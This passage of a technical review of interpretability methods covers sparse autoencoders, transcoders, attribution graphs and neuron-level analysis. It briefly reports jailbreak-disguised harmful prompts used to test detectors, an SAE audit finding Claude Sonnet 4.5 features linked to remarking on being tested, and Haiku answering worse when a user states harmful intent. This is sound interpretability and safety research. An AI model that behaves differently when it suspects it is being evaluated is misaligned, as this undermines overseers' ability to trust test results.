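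The penalty also causes errors. Suppose one feature is present at strength c and the SAE has learned its direction exactly. The loss is (c − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = c − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 1 becomes 0.8, and any strength below 0.2 becomes 0. Raising λ gives shorter lists, but it drops more weak features and understates the rest, a fault known as shrinkage. Penalising the number of active features would avoid this, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that number almost never changes when an entry changes slightly, so its gradient is almost always zero and can't guide training.

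### Variants and the faults they address

Newer SAEs mostly differ in how they decide which features are active. Suppose the encoder computes 3.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 for four features. A ReLU keeps all four. TopK with k = 2 keeps 3.0 and 0.9. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and with thresholds of 0.5, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.3 it keeps 3.0 and 0.4.

| Variant | Rule | Fault it addresses | Fault that remains |
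|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Keep positive values and penalise their sum | Too many active features | Shrinkage |
| TopK | Keep the k largest values | Shrinkage | Simple and complicated tokens get the same number of features |
| JumpReLU | Keep values above a learned threshold | Shrinkage, without fixing the number per token | Some features are active on a large share of tokens |
| Matryoshka | Make the first part of the list reconstruct the activation alone, then longer and longer parts | Specific features that displace general ones | Can miss some of the most frequent features |

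The BatchTopK variant eases TopK's problem by fixing the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. In JumpReLU autoencoders, features active on over 10% of tokens often make no sense. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed most of these features by adding a penalty that grows with the square of a feature's frequency, though this made reconstruction slightly worse.

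Only artificial data can show whether a variant finds the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four variants they tested explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK found 43% of the true features, and JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka found 7–9%, nearly all of which were among the most frequent. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% and BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200.

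TopK had an advantage here because the researchers set k to the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes another synthetic experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50.

### Labelling features automatically

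An SAE produces directions without names, and there are too many for people to label. Researchers therefore use a language model, following a procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for neurons:

1. Collect texts on which the feature is active, with its strength at each token.
2. Ask a language model to describe what the feature responds to.
3. Give a language model only the description and some new texts, and ask it to predict the feature's strength at each token.
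4. Score the description by the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) scored each feature on 540 tokens. The sample included texts on which the feature was only weakly active, because a unit that responds to several things can appear to respond to only one if you check only its strongest activations.

Predicting every strength takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use a simpler test. Korznikov and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and asked it to describe the feature. A second copy of the model then used only that description to judge which of 100 texts activated the feature. The score is the share it judged correctly, and half the texts activated the feature, so guessing gives 0.5. Descriptions that are too broad can still score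 well. For example, the label "animals" will do well for a feature that responds only to lions, because few random texts mention any animal. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count a description as well supported only if it also distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

An unweighted average of the scores can also mislead. Suppose 90 features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while 10 are each active on 20% of tokens and score 0.3. The unweighted average is 0.84. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each score by how often its feature is active, which gives 0.33 and better reflects what a reader would see on a typical token.

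### What "98% of the loss recovered" means

Even well-labelled features may leave out something the model needs. To check, researchers splice the SAE into the model, so that later layers receive ĥ instead of h, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the SAE spliced in and 12.0 with the activation replaced by zeros. The usual score is

(12.0 − 3.2) / (12.0 − 3.0) = 8.8 / 9.0 ≈ 98%

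The score is high mainly because 12.0 is such a bad loss, worse than the 10.8 that guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give. If removing the activation had raised the loss only to 4.0, the same SAE would have scored 80%.

A rise of 0.2 in loss makes the right token about 18% less probable on average, which can correspond to a large drop in capability. Early scaling studies of language models found that loss is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, a model with a loss of 3.2 was trained with (3.0/3.2)²⁰ ≈ 28% of the compute of one with a loss of 3.0. The rise in loss is therefore more informative than the percentage.

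### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activations. One of the researchers rated a sample of neurons and of features from an SAE with 4,096 features, without knowing which were which. The researcher had no hypothesis about the median neuron, but a confident and specific one about the median feature. Some features responded to Hebrew, Arabic script or base64, a way of writing binary data as text. No single neuron matched the Hebrew or base64 feature.

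This SAE recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 features and a different penalty recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into these figures, since they expected each further gain to require more features than the last.

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, using SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. The paper reported features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and security flaws in code. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images although the SAEs were trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

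In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest SAE were never active, compared with 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million active features out of 34 million. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

### Splitting and absorption

The number of features an SAE finds depends on its size. As Bricken and colleagues increased the size from 512 features to 4,096 and then 16,384, the number specific to base64 rose from one to three and then to many more. One of their larger SAEs had over a hundred features that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts. Because of this splitting, we can't use an SAE to count the features in a model. The splitting isn't necessarily an error, though, since base64 text does come in several kinds.

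Absorption is a more serious problem. An SAE may have a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion", but the general feature fails to activate on "lion". The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "lion" as s + t, where s means "starts with L", t means "lion", and the two directions are at right angles with length one. Separate features for s and t would each activate at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature halfway between s and t can reconstruct "lion" perfectly at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Anyone who used the general feature to detect words starting with L would miss "lion", even though the model represents its first letter. Matryoshka SAEs counter this by making the general features useful without the specific ones, and Smith and colleagues considered them a substantial improvement.

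### Different runs, different features

If SAEs recovered the model's own features, two training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features one to one across the two SAEs and counted a match as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. The SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features, and those trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of about 131,000.

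Running more SAEs helped only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good descriptions, so any single run misses features that a person could understand. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones. (Neurons, the main alternative unit, at least don't depend on a second training run.)

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the unshared features matter less than their number suggests. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the SAEs were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Those that almost never reappeared tended to respond to word fragments,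 capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active.

The unstable features from different runs also spanned similar subspaces. Two SAEs can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, so if one SAE lacks a feature that the other has, it may just have divided the same information differently. But the effective dimension of these subspaces is about 60% of the residual stream's, so some overlap would occur by chance.

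### Good scores from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high labelling score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model label 100 features from each SAE. They scored each label by how accurately a language model could use it to judge whether the feature was active on the tokens marked in a text.

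In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A network with random weights still responds similarly to each occurrence of a word, so an SAE can find an easily labeled feature for that word. As a control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, and scores fell to near chance. Bricken and colleagues had also found many single-word features in a one-layer network with shuffled weights, but couldn't make sense of the others. Heap and colleagues likewise found a clearer gap between trained and random networks in their smaller models.

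Trained and random models did differ in the range of tokens their features responded to. This range widened in later layers of trained models, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So SAEs may well find learned concepts in trained models, but the average labelling score can't establish that they do.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and restricted the SAE. In the best-performing version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version's features scored 0.87 for labelling, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. When the researchers used features to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language, the restricted SAE scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

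This comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 along any direction at right angles to it. In a model of width 2,304, unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so training could still aim each feature fairly well. When the directions were fixed, JumpReLU SAEs explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and BatchTopK's editing scores fell from 0.72–0.74 to about 0.6. Even so, SAEs with fixed directions sometimes matched ordinary ones at classifying text with a single feature, since some of their tens of thousands of features will fit a given concept by chance.

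### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that if SAEs were a real advance, they should help with something useful. They tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including some disguised by jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 prompts from other sources for testing, and the test prompts included jailbreaks that were not in the training set. They expected a classifier based on a few SAE features to do well on the new prompts, because it would have less opportunity to pick up irrelevant patterns.

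An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Classifiers using about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

Part of the problem lies in what the SAE leaves out. When the researchers trained linear probes on ĥ instead of h, the AUROC on familiar test prompts fell by only 0.002, but on unfamiliar ones it fell by 0.04 to 0.05. Some of the information needed for the harder prompts was therefore in the residue h − ĥ. The residue also complicates experiments that edit features. Replacing h with an edited ĥ discards the residue, so the effect of the edit gets mixed up with the effect of a poor reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing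 only the chosen feature:

h′ = h + (z_i′ − z_i) d_i

The team stopped prioritizing research on improving SAEs, partly because other groups had found similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE-based probes where they seemed most likely to help: with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a change in the type of text. The SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers write that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

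Steering has produced similar results. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of methods for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A plain difference of means scored 84.5 for language and relevance combined, while a difference of means computed on SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

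In all of these tests, the researchers knew which concept they were looking for. Training a probe requires that knowledge, so the case for using SAEs is stronger when researchers don't have it.

Smith and colleagues found an example while preparing their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods. They doubted that they would have noticed the question marks using probes alone, so the linear probe's excellent score was partly due to the SAE.

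Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature for grammatical errors to find wrong labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They could also find such problems without an SAE, for instance by training a linear probe on the dataset and reading the ordinary texts that activated it most. This works when someone already has two labelled groups to compare and suspects a problem with them.

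Researchers can also use SAEs to compare two versions of a model. They run both versions on the same texts, apply the same SAE to each, and sort the features by how much their activity differs, so they don't have to guess what training changed. In its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic compared earlier and later stages of training this way, and features related to fake or suspicious content were among those whose activity had grown most. The steering experiments described above showed that such features affected how often the model remarked on being tested. That effect is stronger evidence of what the features do than a plausible label, although the doubts about the controls in those experiments still apply.

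Anthropic was still using SAEs in 2026 to investigate transcripts in which its models behaved worryingly. The main difficulty is that even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about punctuation or grammar. In the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson shorten the list by averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature of the new SAE concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

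Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the new SAE's features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from ten using only the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new SAE and 95% with the ordinary one, whose features often contain specific words from the text.

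## Tracing how features cause one another

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An SAE might find features for Dallas, Texas and capitals in the model's activations. But a list of features wouldn't show whether the model used the Texas feature to work out the answer, or had memorised the answer and represented Texas only as a by-product.

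The MLP layer between one set of features and the next makes it hard to trace how the first affects the second. One feature can affect many of the layer's thousands of neurons, and because those neurons are nonlinear, the effects of separate features don't simply add up.

### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it uses a few active features to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

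Transcoders make the connections between features easy to calculate. Let e_t be the encoder vector that feature t uses to read the residual stream, d_s the vector that an earlier feature s writes, and a_s the activation of s. At the same token position, s directly adds a_s (d_s · e_t) to the input of t. Only a_s varies between prompts.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

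a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Training penalises both the prediction errors, summed over layers, and the number and strength of active features.

Letting each CLT feature write to many layers shortens the traced paths, because models often repeat a computation across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in layer 1. The average path from input to output for this prompt fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

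### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues build and test an attribution graph for a single prompt as follows:

1. Replace every MLP layer's output with the CLT's prediction.
2. At each layer and position, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the prediction. These differences are the error nodes.
3. Fix the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values in the original run.
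4. Calculate how much each prompt token, feature and error node contributes to every later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that matter least.
6. Group features that play the same role on this prompt.
7. Change these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After step 3, the altered model's output is identical to the original's, but only because the error nodes force it to be.

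The contribution of feature s to feature t in step 4 is

A_(s→t) = a_s Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

where d_s^ℓ is what s writes at layer ℓ, and J_ℓ combines all the routes from there to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum covers the layers from s up to the one before t. These contributions add up exactly to the input of t. If a "Dallas" feature contributes 2.0 to a "Texas" feature, a "state" feature 0.8 and an error node 0.3, the input is 3.1. (The numbers are invented.) The "Texas" feature is active if 3.1 exceeds its threshold.

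Step 5 needs a measure of indirect influence. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. With these shares in a matrix A, the influence of one node on another along paths of any length is an entry of

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from "say Austin" features and 40% from "Texas" features, and "say Austin" gets half of its input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" on the output is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The default pruning settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

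Hundreds of nodes may remain, so researchers group them by hand. In a prompt where the model had to form an acronym, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped these features together because only the word's first letter, D, mattered in that prompt.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Haiku with a CLT of 30 million features. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both "Texas" and "say a capital" then promote "say Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

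The researchers finalized their feature labels and groups before intervening in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" produced words that weren't capitals. In the most telling test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

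Some of these results are less informative than they look, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature must therefore affect the features it directly feeds. Effects that continue through later steps to the output, as they did with Sacramento, are more informative. Researchers also often had to intervene strongly, setting features to negative multiples of their normal values rather than to zero. Some swaps to places other than US states needed even larger values.

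### How much the graphs leave out

Without error nodes or frozen attention, a replacement model can diverge from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for an 18-layer research model, using a CLT with 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. They counted only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on all text was probably higher. The CLT for Haiku was less accurate, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

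Agreement depends heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on a narrow set of prompts about an AI agent's memory.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of error. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that, when traced back to its source, starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at an error node. One graph for the research model, on a sentence ending in "telephone", scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because errors enter at every step. If a fifth of the input at each step is error, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence is free of error after two steps. With separate transcoders for each layer, the same prompt scored 0.78 for completeness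 and 0.37 for replacement.

Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method, estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement rather than a measured success rate, and they say it is hard to quantify precisely. The published examples all come from that quarter, and even they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

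Sometimes errors hide the whole mechanism behind a response. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter just as much as active ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show this suppression unless someone adds the inactive features. The researchers found these features by comparing Jordan with an invented "Michael Batkin".

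### Explaining where attention goes

Freezing attention leaves another large gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why any head attended to that word. That is the interesting part of an induction head, and researchers had already explained it in a two-layer toy model.

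Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap with query-key attribution. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, and an SAE can write each of these as a sum of features. Multiplying out the two sums splits the score into pairs:

score = Σ_m Σ_n f_m g_n (d_mᵀ W_QK d_n) + terms with biases and errors

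Here f_m is the strength of feature m at the position that attends, and g_n is the strength of feature n at the position that may receive attention. If both strengths are 2 and the bracket is 0.5, the pair adds 2 to the score, before division by the square root of the head's dimension.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads combined a general preference for names with a specific search for the names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had moved information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" position. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of about 3–10% of the heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads in large models match abstract features as well as identical tokens, and this result is good evidence for one such case.

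The researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two layers grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues therefore train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no path along an edge passes through more than one head. However, contributions through MLPs are then no longer linear, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

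When Haiku was asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour fitted, and others if it didn't. Surprisingly, Haiku didn't seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

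Query-key attribution explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all the other positions. Error nodes can also leave its explanations incomplete. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it showed that heads attend to the right option because of "correct answer" features there, but errors obscured how the model had computed those features.

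### Why a harmful purpose changes the answer

Those "correct answer" features helped explain why Haiku became less accurate when told that a user had harmful intentions. In the November 2025 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user intended to do something harmful with the answer, it got only 62 right (48.1%), close to the 50% expected from guessing.

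The researchers considered three explanations and found evidence against two. Haiku could have failed to identify the right answer, but the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. A late layer could have reversed the choice after the attention heads made it, but the heads that normally select the answer no longer attended reliably to the right option, so the problem arose earlier. The third explanation, that something interfered with those heads, remained possible.

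One feature in the queries stood out. In ordinary text, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Pushing this "refuse-and-redirect" feature in the negative direction restored accuracy to 93%. Pushing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, so the recovery is less likely to come from a general disturbance of the model.

The refusal feature reduces attention to the options by interacting with "harm detection" features on them. Its interaction with "correct answer" features was negligible. To judge the size of the interaction with harm detection, the researchers calculated the same measure for 1,000 random pairs of features in one of the answer-selecting heads. The harm-and-refusal pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average, so it strongly reduces attention. The usual signal in favour of the right option is still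 present, but this negative signal competes with it.

This explanation is incomplete. If harm detection on the right option drives attention away, suppressing harm detection there should restore the answer, but it didn't do so consistently. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers, who present the work as preliminary, suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers. They also found interactions with error terms that they couldn't interpret. The base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, still scored 100% with the harmful statements, so later training changed the behaviour, although the mechanism may already have existed.

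### Replications and costs

Other groups can run these experiments on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library circuit-tracer, and EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own implementations. Researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, wrote a joint report on this work. The replications reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing. They are only partly independent, since some of the original researchers contributed to the report. The smaller models also showed less interesting behaviour than Haiku. On GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLTs generally captured more of the computation than per-layer transcoders did, and on GPT-2 this held even when both had the same number of parameters.

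Jin and Harrasse describe a new study in which researchers trained four GPT-2 models on text that was between 20% and 90% English, then used CLTs to examine their features. In all four, features in the middle layers were active across more languages than features near the input or output. Lindsey and colleagues had also found features in Haiku that were shared across languages.

Training the CLT takes the most compute, because every feature needs a separate output vector for each layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU. That CLT would have over 60 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the model. For a CLT with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B, they estimate 3,844 hours. Storage can also be an obstacle, since saving the activations of Llama 1B for a billion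 tokens takes over 130 TB, according to the joint report. Researchers can avoid this by generating activations as they train.

Once a CLT has been trained, an experienced researcher can usually understand the overall picture in a graph in one or two hours, if the method works on that prompt. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the nodes. Its grouping method ignores where features occur and how they influence each other, though people use both when they trace a graph. Attribution graphs can also be built without transcoders. For example, *ADAG* (2026) builds them from the model's own neurons.

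### The right output by a different route

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warns that a transcoder might learn a different mechanism from the one it replaces. CLTs carry a particular risk of this because one feature can write to the outputs of several layers. Suppose a model's first layer detects that A and B are both present, and its second layer combines that result with C. A CLT that copied this process would need two active features when all three are present. The sparsity penalty favours a single first-layer feature for "A, B and C" that writes the outputs of both layers. The graph would then show the model's two steps as one.

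*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a toy model that computes logical functions through known steps. The CLTs turned multi-step circuits into sums of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs. Something similar may have happened with the Copenhagen prompt, where the graph from per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph did not.

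Training a replacement model to match the original's outputs more closely doesn't necessarily improve its replacement score. In the joint report, extra training for GPT-2's transcoders reduced the KL divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Addition shows another way a graph can miss structure. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one set of paths for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which has the right first digit but the wrong last one. The graph includes features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other researchers have evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, like the clock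 algorithm. The joint report suggests that transcoders "shatter" such shapes into separate features. Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as largely compatible, but a graph for one sum doesn't show the general rule.

To test mechanisms more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed features in the research model and compared the results with the graphs' predictions. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they disturbed the original model and its error-corrected replacement in the same way, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the match got much worse over further layers. A graph's predictions are therefore more reliable over the next few layers than over a long chain of effects.

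CLTs tend to skip steps, which would hide the Texas step in Haiku's graph rather than create it. The same tendency could have exaggerated the direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs cannot establish a shared mechanism, but also notes that researchers measure the effects of their interventions in the original model. The change to "Sacramento" is therefore better evidence for the Texas step than the graph is, though it doesn't confirm the rest of the graph.

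## Using neurons or pieces of the weights as the units

A transcoder is a separately trained network, so it can compute the model's output differently from how the model does. Researchers can avoid this risk by describing parts of the model itself. The simplest candidates are the MLP neurons, which much of the field gave up on because it considered them polysemantic. Other candidates are pieces of the weight matrices, or the individual weights of a model trained to have very few nonzero weights.

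### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

Cammarata helped produce the early evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found that a car feature in InceptionV1, an image classifier, seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in spare capacity for later neurons to recover. Cammarata later re-examined this and found that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

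InceptionV1's last layer was also important evidence, because almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Superposition would lead us to expect them to pack more unrelated things into each neuron instead.

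Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it detected earlier in training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron only after training might well think its inputs were unrelated.

### Neuron poles and weak activations

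The claim about language models rests on a different kind of evidence. The MLPs in most current models are gated, so a neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g) · u

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to 0 when g is very negative. The other value, u, can have either sign, so the activation can too. With g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 if u = 2 and −5.7 if u = −2. The neuron's positive and negative sides are called its poles. They are worth counting separately because they can respond to quite different texts and they push the residual stream in opposite directions. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

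In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The newer study had better tools and a more modern model, but the result also depends on how many weak activations researchers count. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on text about the *Titanic*, 2 on other sea voyages and 1 on steam engines. Cammarata describes a neuron like this, though the numbers here are invented. The neuron has one topic if researchers count only activations of at least half the maximum, but three if they count those of at least a tenth.

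Ignoring weak activations is reasonable only if the model can do without them. If a neuron reaches 10 on one token in 100,000 and 1 on one token in 1,000, the weak activations add up to ten times as much as the strong ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by 2.9%. By the rough scaling rule used above for SAEs, that is like training the model with 56% of the compute. So weak activations do matter, but much less than their number suggests.

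### Testing descriptions of neurons

Tigges and colleagues also studied what each neuron does when it is strongly active. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, one neuron's main mode concerned Colorado, but it had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

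AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The model also predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and using these predictions in place of the removed neuron's activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

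The 95% figure is the weakest of these results, because random text rarely mentions Colorado and even a vague description would do well. The simulation is a harder test, but it covers only strong activations. High scores should also be compared with those of units that have no special status, since SAEs trained on random networks can score well too. Tigges and colleagues therefore included random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes. These baselines are demanding because a random direction's top examples can also look coherent. The direction mixes thousands of neurons, but its highest values may come from whichever one happens to be extremely active.

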